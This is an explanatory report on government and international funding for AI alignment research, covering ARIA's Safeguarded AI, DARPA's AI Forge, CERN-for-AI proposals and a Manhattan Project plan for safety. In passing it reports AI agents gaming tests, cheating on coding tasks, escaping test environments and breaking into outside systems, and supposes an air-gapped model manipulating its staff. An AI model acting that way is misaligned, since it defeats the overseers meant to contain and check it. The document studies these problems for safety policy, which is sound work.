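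Dalrymple called the safeguard that would demand this proof a "gatekeeper". For an AI system that controls a power grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI models write a mathematical model of the grid, which describes how demand, weather and faults can change it. Human experts review each revision.
2. They write a precise definition of safety. One of Dalrymple's examples requires that the chance of the AI system harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing is below 1 in 10,000.
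3. An AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets this definition in the mathematical grid. It produces a proof certificate, a record of the argument that a small and simple program can check.
4. If the checker accepts the certificate, the controller may run on the real grid.

A sound checker can verify the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI model that found the proof. Similarly, finding the two prime factors of a very long number can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can check the result by multiplying them. A mistaken or deceptive model could fail to find a proof, but it could not get a false one past the checker. Checking proofs this way is one possible way to oversee a system more capable than its overseers.

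The proof applies only to the mathematical model of the grid. If the engineers forgot to include in the model that one storm can bring down two power lines at once, the controller could pass every check and still cause a blackout. Dalrymple's plan addresses this partly through human review and partly through a modelling language that can express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. That may be enough for a power grid, which engineers understand well. Listing all the ways a conversation with a chatbot could harm a person seems much harder.

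Dalrymple knew that most people thought the idea was either impossible or too slow to be useful, and he organised the programme around their doubts. The table shows the three technical areas and what later happened to each.

| Technical area in 2024 | Doubt it was meant to answer | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: languages and software for the models, safety definitions and proofs | Nobody can define real-world safety formally | ARIA expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
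| Machine learning: AI systems that can build the models and pass the checks | Provably safe AI would not be competitive | ARIA cancelled it in November 2025 |
| Applications: trials in areas such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications | Nobody would use it | ARIA moved the focus to cybersecurity |

Beyond power grids, Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He used a simplified game-theory model to work out when they would have reason to agree. Under its assumptions, an agreement could be stable if this approach made superhuman AI safe to release within 15 years and, in the meantime, earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would be worth.

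The first call offered £3.5 million for work on the theory, according to ARIA (2024). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams at Oxford, Edinburgh, York and other universities, and several independent researchers and small non-profits. Many of them work on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, because the programme needs to combine models of very different things. Nine teams across the UK then began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One application team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

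### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The largest grant in the plan was £18 million for machine learning, to go to one non-profit organisation. ARIA wanted an organisation that could do serious technical work and whose governance would keep it committed to the interests of humanity. It offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. The winner was to start at the beginning of 2026, and ARIA expected the work to continue until the programme ended in late 2027.

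Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities his programme needed would "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop the selection, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

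Dalrymple in effect applied a test of additionality. ARIA's programmes are supposed to achieve things that would be unlikely without ARIA, and he had concluded that frontier developers would build much of this anyway. NSF, by contrast, planned to award standard grants, which commit a fixed sum for a fixed period. ARIA's flexibility is attractive because it lets a funder avoid spending nearly a third of its budget on something that no longer seems necessary.

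However, the teams that had prepared proposals lost the chance of a grant for reasons unrelated to the quality of their proposals. The decision also depended on a forecast by very few people. A peer-review panel might have made a worse decision, but one person's change of mind could less easily have ended the competition.

ARIA later dropped a planned second call for applications in energy, supply chains and similar fields, but existing projects could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme was based on the assumption that companies might not openly release AI with dangerous uses, and that this proved wrong. Demonstrating a safer way to offer such AI was therefore less useful than helping to defend against it. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on it from the start, replaced him as director.

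Ammann published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She said that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead try to make society more resilient. The new problem is that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If the same kind of AI can also write proofs, a small program can check them, and people can concentrate on whether the safety definitions are right.

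An earlier DARPA programme set a good precedent for this by building software with mathematical proofs of its security. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. But the effort of writing proofs by hand grows quickly with the size of the software. Kathleen Fisher, who ran that DARPA programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

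ARIA's cybersecurity call ran from 18 May to 1 July 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) lists grants of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that tries to break it. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code used on millions of Android devices. ARIA now also accepts proposals at any time, reviews them every quarter and has the teams work in eight-week cycles.

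Not all of this work is clearly alignment research. A provably secure phone protects its owner from hackers whether or not any AI system is aligned. Containing AI agents is closer, since it is part of AI control. Dalrymple also suggested that frontier developers could use the tools to train their models. A model rewarded for proving its code correct has to show that the code works in every case, so it cannot succeed with a trick that passes a few tests. This could reduce the kind of cheating that METR saw on programming tasks, provided that the formal definition of "correct" matches what the user wanted.

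The programme began as a way to make powerful AI safe, but it now also has to assume that other people's alignment research will make AI safe enough to help with the work. Ammann plans to use AI agents without blindly trusting them, but she says their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

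### DARPA and the AI Action Plan

DARPA was also interested in mathematical guarantees. It announced its AI Quantified programme in May 2024, with proposals due by 13 August (DARPA 2024). DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* notes that current methods give AI systems quizzes like those people take, and that a system may answer differently if someone rewords the question. The researchers hope to find mathematics that shows when a model will have an ability, when it will not, and why. Kitware, one of the contractors, is building a toolkit to evaluate the researchers' methods.

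AI Quantified is mostly research on evaluation. It would help an officer decide whether a model can reliably summarise intelligence reports. A model that can do this might still choose to leave something out, and the programme doesn't focus on that problem.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked for a technology programme closer to alignment, led by DARPA with NSF and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with companies on testing AI. The programme was to cover AI control, interpretability (the study of why a model behaves as it does) and adversarial robustness (making a model work properly when somebody is trying to fool or attack it).

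The reason was partly military. As Breaking Defense reported, the plan noted that experts often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan also proposed hackathons for outside experts to look for weaknesses in AI systems. IAPS, an AI policy research institute, noted that the three subjects were also to go into the government's national strategy for AI research. Joe O'Brien, a researcher there, welcomed this but also wanted money for subjects that industry neglects, such as what happens when many AI agents interact.

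DARPA, NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation responded with AI Forge, a programme that funds university teams. They began with a workshop in January 2026, at which eight frontier developers and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence bodies helped to choose the problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists the resulting challenges, which the agency intends to revise every six months. Some of them could come straight from an alignment agenda:

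- **Asking for help.** A model may pursue the wrong goal because its designers specified the goal badly, or because what it learned in training fails in a new situation. Researchers should find ways to make it recognise when it is unsure, and stop to ask a person.
- **Honest explanations.** People cannot examine every large model by hand, but an automated system may produce explanations that sound convincing and are false. Researchers need ways to verify them.
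- **Containing agents.** Designers should assume that an AI agent's goals may differ from its operator's, and limit what it can do. Checking every action would be too slow, so one option is to require approval only for the risky ones.
- **Tests that models cannot game.** Capable agents may learn that they are in a test and behave differently. The agency wants evaluations that can still predict how they will behave in use.

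DARPA defines "AI control" as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is very close to what AISI and most researchers call alignment. DARPA's document also uses the term for containing untrusted agents, which is what AISI means by control. A search of American budgets for "alignment" would therefore miss this programme, even though it clearly includes alignment.

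DARPA also makes the public-goods argument for this research. It hopes universities can do the early, uncertain work and show frontier developers which ideas are worth more investment. It has promised the universities access to frontier-scale compute and models, which few of them could afford.

However, AI Forge has been slow to start. In June 2026 the agencies asked universities what they could offer, and *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* required each university to send a single response, authorised by its head of research or another senior officer. The agencies would then invite short proposals and hold a "Pitch Day". Granted AI, a company that tracks funding opportunities, says the projects will last a year and receive roughly $750,000 to $3 million each. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the site that hosts the programme's research forum, listed 129 participating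 institutions but still no active projects, and its *AI Forge* page showed that the first application cycle had closed.

### Canada, and the money for AI in science

The Canadian government set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. As part of the institute's research, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that funds science, runs a programme of projects proposed by academics, while the National Research Council, a government research body, works on problems the government chooses. The institute's work covers AI safety broadly, so not all of the C$50 million is for alignment. Canada's and Australia's clearest support for alignment research by name is their institutes' backing of the Alignment Project, a UK fund.

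Governments spend much more on using AI to do science than on aligning it. President Trump launched the largest recent American effort, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. The mission is public funding for AI research only in a loose sense, since its purpose is to make discoveries with AI.

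Alignment research can overlap with the use of AI for science. If an AI system proposes a new battery material and no human expert fully understands its reasoning, somebody still has to decide whether to believe it. AI Forge's challenges include finding ways to check scientific results from systems that know more than the people judging them. A project on that problem would count as alignment research even if a science programme paid for it, but one that only used the system to find better batteries would not.

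### Slow cycles and loose labels

Critics of public funding say its procedures are too slow for a field in which models improve every few months. The dates partly support this criticism, but they also show that some agencies move much faster than others.

| Programme | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Call opened in February 2023 | Awards in October 2023 | 8 months |
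| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | Call opened in May 2026 | Eight projects public by late November 2026 | About 6 months at most |
| AI Forge | White House request in July 2025 | No active projects in late August 2026 | More than 13 months |

NSF was quicker than its reputation suggests. It announced the first awards about five months after the deadline, and took about as long from call to award as the Alignment Project, which AISI had designed for speed. AI Forge took longer because the agencies first had to agree on the problems and set up a forum to manage the work. They only need to do this once, so later cycles should be faster if the programme continues.

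The time from award to result may be a bigger problem. Researchers who won NSF grants in October 2023 had written their proposals by that May. A four-year project from that round would end in late 2027, after several generations of frontier models. The delay matters less for a mathematical theory than for an experiment on a particular chatbot, and doctoral students need long grants. AI Forge's one-year projects suit fast experiments better but could leave a student without funding long before the thesis is done.

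ARIA's experience suggests that being able to change plans matters more to a funder than choosing grantees a few months sooner. Its original plan was out of date within two years of publication, even though its director knew the field well and had thought hard about the future. Under rigid rules, ARIA might have spent £18 million on machine-learning work that its director no longer believed in. Instead, it changed the programme's purpose. That was probably sensible, but it took money away from the original question of how to guarantee that a powerful AI system acts safely.

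The complaint that labels are too broad is harder to answer. In NSF's programme, "safety" covered both the long-term behaviour of generative AI and the stability of power systems. A separate UK government research fund is meant to address safety and security challenges in AI, and also to remove barriers to its adoption in areas such as finance and healthcare. Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director of NSF, said that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security, even though its stated subjects are interpretability, control and robustness. Agencies have good reason to choose broad labels, which attract more applicants and political support.

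The agencies used broad labels but still set standards. NSF refused proposals that would only make a system more accurate, and required every team to define safety and explain how it would test for it. ARIA published its reasons when it moved towards cybersecurity. The broad labels mainly make it hard to count spending on alignment. These programmes' budgets add up to well over £60 million, but only part of that pays for work on what AI systems are trying to do. Total budgets don't show how large that part is, but NSF published a summary of each project in its first round, which is enough to make a rough estimate.

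## Proposals for an international laboratory modelled on CERN

Countries could also pool their money in a central laboratory instead of spreading it over many grants. Nearly every proposal for such a laboratory refers to CERN.

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes CERN's purpose as fundamental research for the common good, on a scale that no single country could afford. Each member state pays according to its national income and has one vote on the CERN Council, which sets the budget and overall policy. Physicists from universities in many countries run experiments on shared accelerators.

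CERN appeals to people who work on AI policy because governments that had recently been at war paid for it together, and it succeeded. It is a civilian institution and publishes its results. According to *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, it also employs about 70% of the world's leading particle physicists. Its name is now an attractive label for almost any large public AI project. Darryl Wright, who studied the analogy for a 2023 course on AI governance, found some of the proposals vague and could not tell whether they aimed to make AI safer or more capable.

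### Three projects under one name

The smallest proposal is for a laboratory that would do only safety research, looking for alignment methods while companies build frontier models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that the world will eventually need a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research between countries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A safety-only laboratory would suit a company like his, which could use the results and keep building its own models.

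A larger proposal is for a European institution that would train its own advanced models and make them unusually trustworthy. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is its main advocate. It also wants the institution to strengthen Europe's economy and security, so alignment is only one of several purposes.

The most ambitious proposal would bring all frontier development under joint control. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, favours a version in which companies and countries gradually merge their efforts. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a stricter version that relies on controlling the chip trade. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could build up large amounts of compute. All frontier training would take place in one facility, which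 would share its models under the supervision of an international inspection agency.

These proposals would affect competition very differently. A safety laboratory would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, a European model-builder would add one, and joint control would eventually reduce the number to one.

### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

The European proposal has the most detailed plan. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues estimated that it would cost €31.5 billion over three years:

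| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

The €13 billion would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", which each combine two AI chips, at about €65,000 apiece. The staff budget is based on 3,000 people at an average cost of €500,000 a year. The energy figure looks too high, since the report's assumed electricity price and power use come to about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly changes the total. More than three-quarters of the money would go on chips, connections and buildings.

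Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips because they expected that number to be competitive with the leading companies by 2026. The companies soon raised their spending. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), the think tank's follow-up report, notes that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in a single year. Matching the leading companies would therefore cost more now than the 2024 estimate.

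The laboratory would house all its chips on at most five campuses. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange data at high speed, so the run becomes much less efficient if they are far apart. Politicians will want to give every member country a data centre, and Juijn and colleagues say that this kind of compromise has hurt European AI investments before. With five campuses, each would hold 40,000 superchips, whereas spending limits in the EU's existing AI Factories programme allow only about 5,000 per site.

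#### The research agenda

Petropoulos and colleagues divide the research into four areas. Foundational programmes would study how AI systems work and how to make them reliable, through interpretability, designs with mathematical guarantees and better methods of reasoning. Scaling programmes would use the results to build large models. Applied programmes would use those models for problems such as managing a power grid. Hardware programmes would develop more efficient chips and tamper-resistant features that help outsiders verify how chips are used.

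At least 25% of spending on compute and staff would have to go to the foundational programmes. The report warns that without this rule, resources might shift towards short-term results. Based on the 2024 cost estimate, this minimum would be roughly €7.5 billion over three years, more than 200 times the first round of the Alignment Project. Some of that would pay for work that companies already have reason to do, such as reducing factual errors. But even if only a fifth went to alignment, that would be much more than any grant programme described earlier.

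The laboratory would borrow a lot from ARIA. A programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before experts, then have five to seven years to carry it out. Most programmes would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe. Programmes that produced dangerous knowledge, or needed a team to work closely together for years, would employ their own staff, often in a secure building. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept a failure rate of 90% if the successes were important enough.

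They also apply a test of additionality, meaning whether the research would happen anyway, which may be hard to judge. Their example of research on mathematical guarantees is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, part of which later failed such a test. It is also unclear whether interpretability research would pass, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind already work on it.

#### Who would be in charge

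Governments would control the laboratory through a board with one representative from each member country. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a large majority. The board would appoint the executive director and approve important decisions about building and releasing models, but stay out of daily management. Companies could advise the board but not vote.

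Two boards of independent experts would report to the governments' representatives. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission (the name does not refer to AI alignment), publish some of its findings, and advise on the choice of the first programmes. It would also write a plan for changing the laboratory's governance as AI became more powerful. For instance, the plan might require wider security clearances once a model passed a certain level of ability. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to build larger models and how widely to release them.

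Neither expert board could stop a release on its own. If the governments wanted to release a model for economic reasons and the experts thought it unsafe, the governments could release it anyway. Petropoulos and colleagues consider this democratic, and prefer open political control to political influence behind the scenes. The Scaling and Deployment Board's overlapping roles are a more awkward problem. It would help write the laboratory's safety rules, share responsibility for enforcing them, and carry out the "independent" audits of how well they worked, so a separate auditor would be better.

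Full membership would be open at first to EU and European Economic Area countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive research. Members that pass on secret technology would face penalties under the plan, from loss of voting rights to expulsion. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, is not among the proposed founders.

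The laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models, license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them remotely.

#### The legal form and the money

An international treaty like CERN's would take too long. Konrad Seifert, who describes his own history of CERN as close to propaganda, counts almost four and a half years from the first public proposal in December 1949 to full ratification. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking instead, a body that the EU can create for research and technology under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Joint Undertakings can take money from the EU, national governments and companies, do commercial work, and admit countries outside the EU.

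EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed. Its staffing is a less encouraging precedent for the AI laboratory, which would need 3,000 employees. Joint Undertakings can set their own employment terms, but EuroHPC adopted restrictive ones and had only 36 employees after its latest recruitment drive, according to the EU's auditors.

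The laboratory would cost about €10.5 billion a year. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has about €95 billion for seven years, or roughly €14 billion a year. Juijn and colleagues therefore suggest joint borrowing, as the EU did during the COVID-19 pandemic, or a large contribution from companies. They admit that some companies might try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed. Borrowing would also affect the research, because the laboratory would have to earn enough to repay the loans, which would be easier with popular products than with alignment methods.

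### Brundage's plan for joint control

In Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the sequence matters more than the budget. A small group of companies and countries would start the project, and others would join over time. They would work through four steps:

1. Design and build chips and data centres secure enough to resist theft by the most capable states.
2. Speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for making AI much more intelligent than people while keeping it aligned with human values.
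3. Combine compute, staff and secret methods to build that AI.
4. Share it, mostly in weaker versions, with the rest of the world.

Brundage puts security first because there is little point in being careful if a reckless group can steal the result. He puts safety before the big increase in capability for a similar reason. He expects the steps to overlap and does not ask companies to stop improving their models during the first two.

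The second step is the closest to alignment research. Companies would test one another's models, which they rarely do now, so the best safety engineers would no longer help only their own employer. Outside scientists could study the inner workings of the most capable models in a secure setting. The project would also use AI systems as safety researchers, under human supervision, and ask the public how much risk to accept. Brundage mentions a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as a possible limit for each new level of capability.

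Brundage thinks that merging projects would give safety research more time. Companies with similar capabilities can't easily slow down, because a rival may overtake them. A project with a very large lead could pause for months to fix a problem. This depends on the lead being real, and a secret project outside the group could erase it. Brundage suggests limiting how many people know each of the merged project's technical secrets to make copying harder, but he worries that this would make outsiders trust the project less.

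Joint control could also give enormous power to whoever runs the project. Brundage would keep the technology in one place but spread the decisions among many people, perhaps including randomly chosen citizens. He agrees that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and says its founders should decide in advance how to close it. Countries might join to gain access to advanced AI or to reduce the threat from rivals, and companies might join to avoid nationalisation or heavy regulation.

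Brundage writes that the main obstacle to support for a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan that deals with feasibility and with the interests of companies and countries. His essay is meant to fill some of this gap, but he acknowledges that it leaves out how the project would commercialise its inventions and that he is unsure what to do about military AI. He also points to the very low trust between the United States and China. Such a project would probably succeed or fail on these questions, so his plan is more useful for understanding what joint control could achieve than for working out how to establish it.

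### What the European Union has set up

Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council on 18 July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. She said it would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The International Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, welcomed this but complained in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that earlier proposals had focused narrowly on scientists' use of AI.

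On 3 November 2025 the Commission launched the pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which was closer to those earlier proposals. The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025) calls it a virtual institute whose aims include better cancer treatments and solutions to environmental problems. According to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception*, the Commission intends RAISE to fulfil the promise of a CERN for AI, but it will link existing facilities across Europe instead of creating a central one. A Commission official described it as a way for a biologist in Copenhagen or a climate scientist in Warsaw to use large-scale AI.

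The pilot's core is €107 million in grants, about 0.3% of what Juijn and colleagues wanted. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* lists another €600 million for access to "gigafactories", the EU's planned large AI data centres. *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025) also lists €75 million to train researchers.

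RAISE does include some research on AI itself. The European Commission's *Apply AI*, under the "Science for AI" part of the pilot, is a call for proposals from a consortium of leading European AI institutes, justified by Europe's technological sovereignty. A consortium could use such a grant for interpretability or alignment, but the budget figures above include no specific amount for either. Most of the pilot, like the American Genesis Mission, is public funding for using AI in science.

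According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026), RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, and the Commission was seeking scientists for its advisory board, with applications open until 4 September. The board is supposed to help steer both fundamental AI research and AI for science, so it could still give alignment a larger place. The Centre for Future Generations hopes RAISE could become the research hub of the Centre's own plan if the Commission designs it properly. Two years after the promise, the EU has neither a central laboratory nor a public programme for alignment on that scale.

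### How far the analogy holds

Particle physicists have to share a large accelerator because part of one produces no results. By contrast, 200,000 chips split among ten sites can still run thousands of AI experiments, and only training a very large model needs most of them together. The CERN analogy therefore fits building frontier models much better than it fits most alignment research. Baines and colleagues, for example, tested alignment midtraining on models that anyone can download.

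CERN has never had to compete with business for physicists or equipment, because no company sells proton collisions. An AI laboratory would have to outbid some of the richest companies in the world for both. CERN's founders did share one concern with Europe's AI researchers today, which was that scientists were leaving for better-equipped American laboratories. Juijn and colleagues describe the same problem in AI: only 71% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13% have gone to the United States. But CERN could offer physicists a machine that would be among the best in the world for years, while an AI laboratory's computers would hold that position only until its rivals bought more chips.

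CERN's openness was partly a political choice. Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who did much of the work of founding it, wanted science without military involvement. Seifert also suggests, partly from his own inference, that the US government supported a laboratory without nuclear reactors because it would strengthen European science while slowing the spread of weapons. Openness was easier for CERN because it could leave out the dangerous part of its subject. An AI laboratory that builds frontier models can't do this, because the same model may help both a doctor and someone planning a cyber-attack. The laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would keep its most sensitive research secret. A laboratory that did only safety research could publish much more.

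AI chips also age much faster than CERN's accelerators. CERN's Proton Synchrotron started up in 1959 and still supplies particles to newer machines. AI chips last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. The AI laboratory's buildings and power supplies would last longer. Replacing €13 billion of chips every four years would cost €3.25 billion a year at the original price, before any expansion. CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding, and Petropoulos and colleagues want a similar commitment for AI. Over seven years, members would pay for nearly two sets of chips.

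CERN is good evidence that countries can share control of expensive science and keep funding it, but it never had private competitors, so it is weak evidence that a public laboratory could keep up with them.

### Falling behind the companies and adding to the race

Critics expect a European laboratory that builds models to be two or three generations behind the companies. Juijn and colleagues partly agree. They say Europe should fund neglected approaches rather than try to beat American companies at their current one, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of confidential improvements. They also argue that most companies copy one another, so their efforts are likely to fail together. OpenAI made the same argument for independent bets in support of the Alignment Project, but the European proposal would put far more compute behind each bet.

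That is a good answer for research on new kinds of AI system, whose inventors need not own the best existing model. It is less convincing for problems that appear only in the most capable models. For example, if frontier models learn to recognise tests and hide how they would otherwise behave, researchers may not be able to study this properly in a model two generations old.

Frontier-scale compute is also harder to justify for a laboratory that does not plan to compete directly. Juijn and colleagues reply that any successful method will need a lot of compute to scale up, that good researchers go where the compute is, and that pursuing several approaches costs more than pursuing one. Petropoulos and colleagues cite the rapid progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had relatively modest resources, as evidence that the richest developer will not always win. But if DeepSeek did well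 with less, the laboratory might also do its research for much less than €30 billion. The 2024 report itself recommends a cheaper option if open-weight models keep up with the best closed ones, which is to build on the open-weight models instead of repeating the work.

Another objection is that a public laboratory that trains frontier models would become another competitor. Its members would want a return on their investment, and companies might speed up in response. Petropoulos and colleagues hope the laboratory would set a higher safety standard that others would follow. This could happen if customers preferred its models. But they also promise economic growth and security "from day one", and governments that have borrowed billions may be impatient if a safety test delays a release.

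Brundage's plan would reduce the number of competitors if the main ones join. However, he expects progress to accelerate once they combine their compute and secrets, which he calls the most dangerous step if done carelessly. He thinks that even a fairly reckless version may be safer than letting companies continue as they are. That is a guess, and someone who expects a few companies to become more careful over time could reasonably guess the opposite.

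The objection is much weaker against a laboratory that does only safety research, although Blomquist and colleagues' warning that some safety work also makes models more capable would still apply. A small safety laboratory would lack what made the larger plans attractive to politicians, such as European products and independence from American suppliers. This may be why the most detailed plan is not for a laboratory of this kind.

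### A laboratory or an inspectorate

Some critics think a lack of research is not the main problem. Companies do not always use the safety measures they already know, and a laboratory with no authority over them would not change that. These critics want an international agreement with clear limits first, and then an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. They point out that governments often agree on general terms before settling the technical details. To protect the ozone layer, for example, countries signed the Vienna Convention and then added specific controls through the Montreal Protocol.

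In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, propose an agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could continue without catastrophic risks. People could keep using AI applications that are safe today. The agreement would give alignment research more time, but a laboratory that trained ever larger models could violate it.

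On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published a letter with more limited demands. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. They wrote it after AI models escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they want an international body to set standards for containing models that can carry out cyber-attacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. They also want developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Because they do not consider voluntary promises enough, they want companies to adopt strict containment at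 once, while governments work on a formal system.

The letter contains some good evidence for the enforcement camp. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which stronger barriers and procedures could have prevented without new science. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to humanity's existence. Even if he is right, inspections could still be justified, since engineers in other industries also have to follow safety standards. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the EU's AI Act is already sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

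Besides inspection, the signatories want more emphasis on safety research and containment technology, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Bengio leads LawZero, which has a grant from the Alignment Project. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a body similar to the proposed regulator, a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and collect reports of incidents.

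Containment is also easier to inspect than alignment. An inspector can check whether a computer is connected to the internet, but has no comparable way to check what goals a model has, or whether it will follow its instructions once it is more capable than its overseers. A treaty could forbid developers to build such models, as Scher and colleagues propose, but it would not provide a way to build them safely. If governments do not agree on a ban, they will need alignment research as well as rules.

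An inspectorate would also need its own research. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but AI inspectors would often have to examine weights and training methods that a company or government wants to keep secret. Brundage says several problems need work before any CERN for AI could begin, including how to let sceptical outsiders verify that a system is safe without making it easier to steal.

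## Proposals for a national crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project

A government that doesn't want to wait for an international agreement could start its own crash programme. Some people who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" want to make advanced AI safe, while others want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a rival country does. A safety project succeeds if it produces systems people can trust, even if they arrive late, but a country could win a race to AGI with a system that nobody can control. Some plans combine the two aims, usually on the grounds that a country with a long lead has time to be careful.

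### Hammond's plan for a safety project

Samuel Hammond, an economist, set out a plan for the safety version in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a weak form of AGI in 2026. Hammond thought that ordinary government procedure, with its long consultations, was too slow for this. His project would have five functions:

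1. Bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules, so that they stop racing one another.
2. Build government-owned data centres with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet.
3. Compel the companies to work together on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
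4. Give academics and other outside scientists a place to study the inner workings of large models.
5. Run a cloud service where the government could train models for its own use. This would keep its data private and make it less dependent on a few companies.

Hammond proposed a joint venture overseen by officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, since he thought a friendly talk with the companies at the White House would not be enough. The officials would sort AI research into three tiers, much as biologists sort laboratories by danger. Companies could keep extending existing models freely. To build a model slightly more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's secure data centres. Compute could serve as a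 rough measure of risk, and officials would lower the compute limit if training became more efficient. The disclosure rules would cover every AI company under US jurisdiction.

The boldest part of Hammond's plan was for the government to use those data centres to build models far more powerful than any company could profitably build, including some that researchers had reason to think dangerous. Researchers could push these models to their limits to see whether they deceived people or sought power. They could also deliberately train some models to behave badly, which Hammond considered too risky for a private company. The aim was to see failures years before they could appear in a commercial product. He accepted that such a model might become superintelligent very quickly, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. An air gap only partly protects against this, since a sufficiently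 persuasive model could still manipulate the people who work with it.

Much of the remaining compute would go to interpretability. Hammond cited an experiment in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons, or small processing units, of the much older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or 0.3%, received an explanation that accounted for at least 80% of their behaviour. Models might be easier to understand if developers designed them for that purpose, but companies were not eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that would perform worse. This is an example of the public-goods problem. To avoid duplicating existing work, Hammond wanted the leading alignment organisations to help set the project's priorities, or even to run it.

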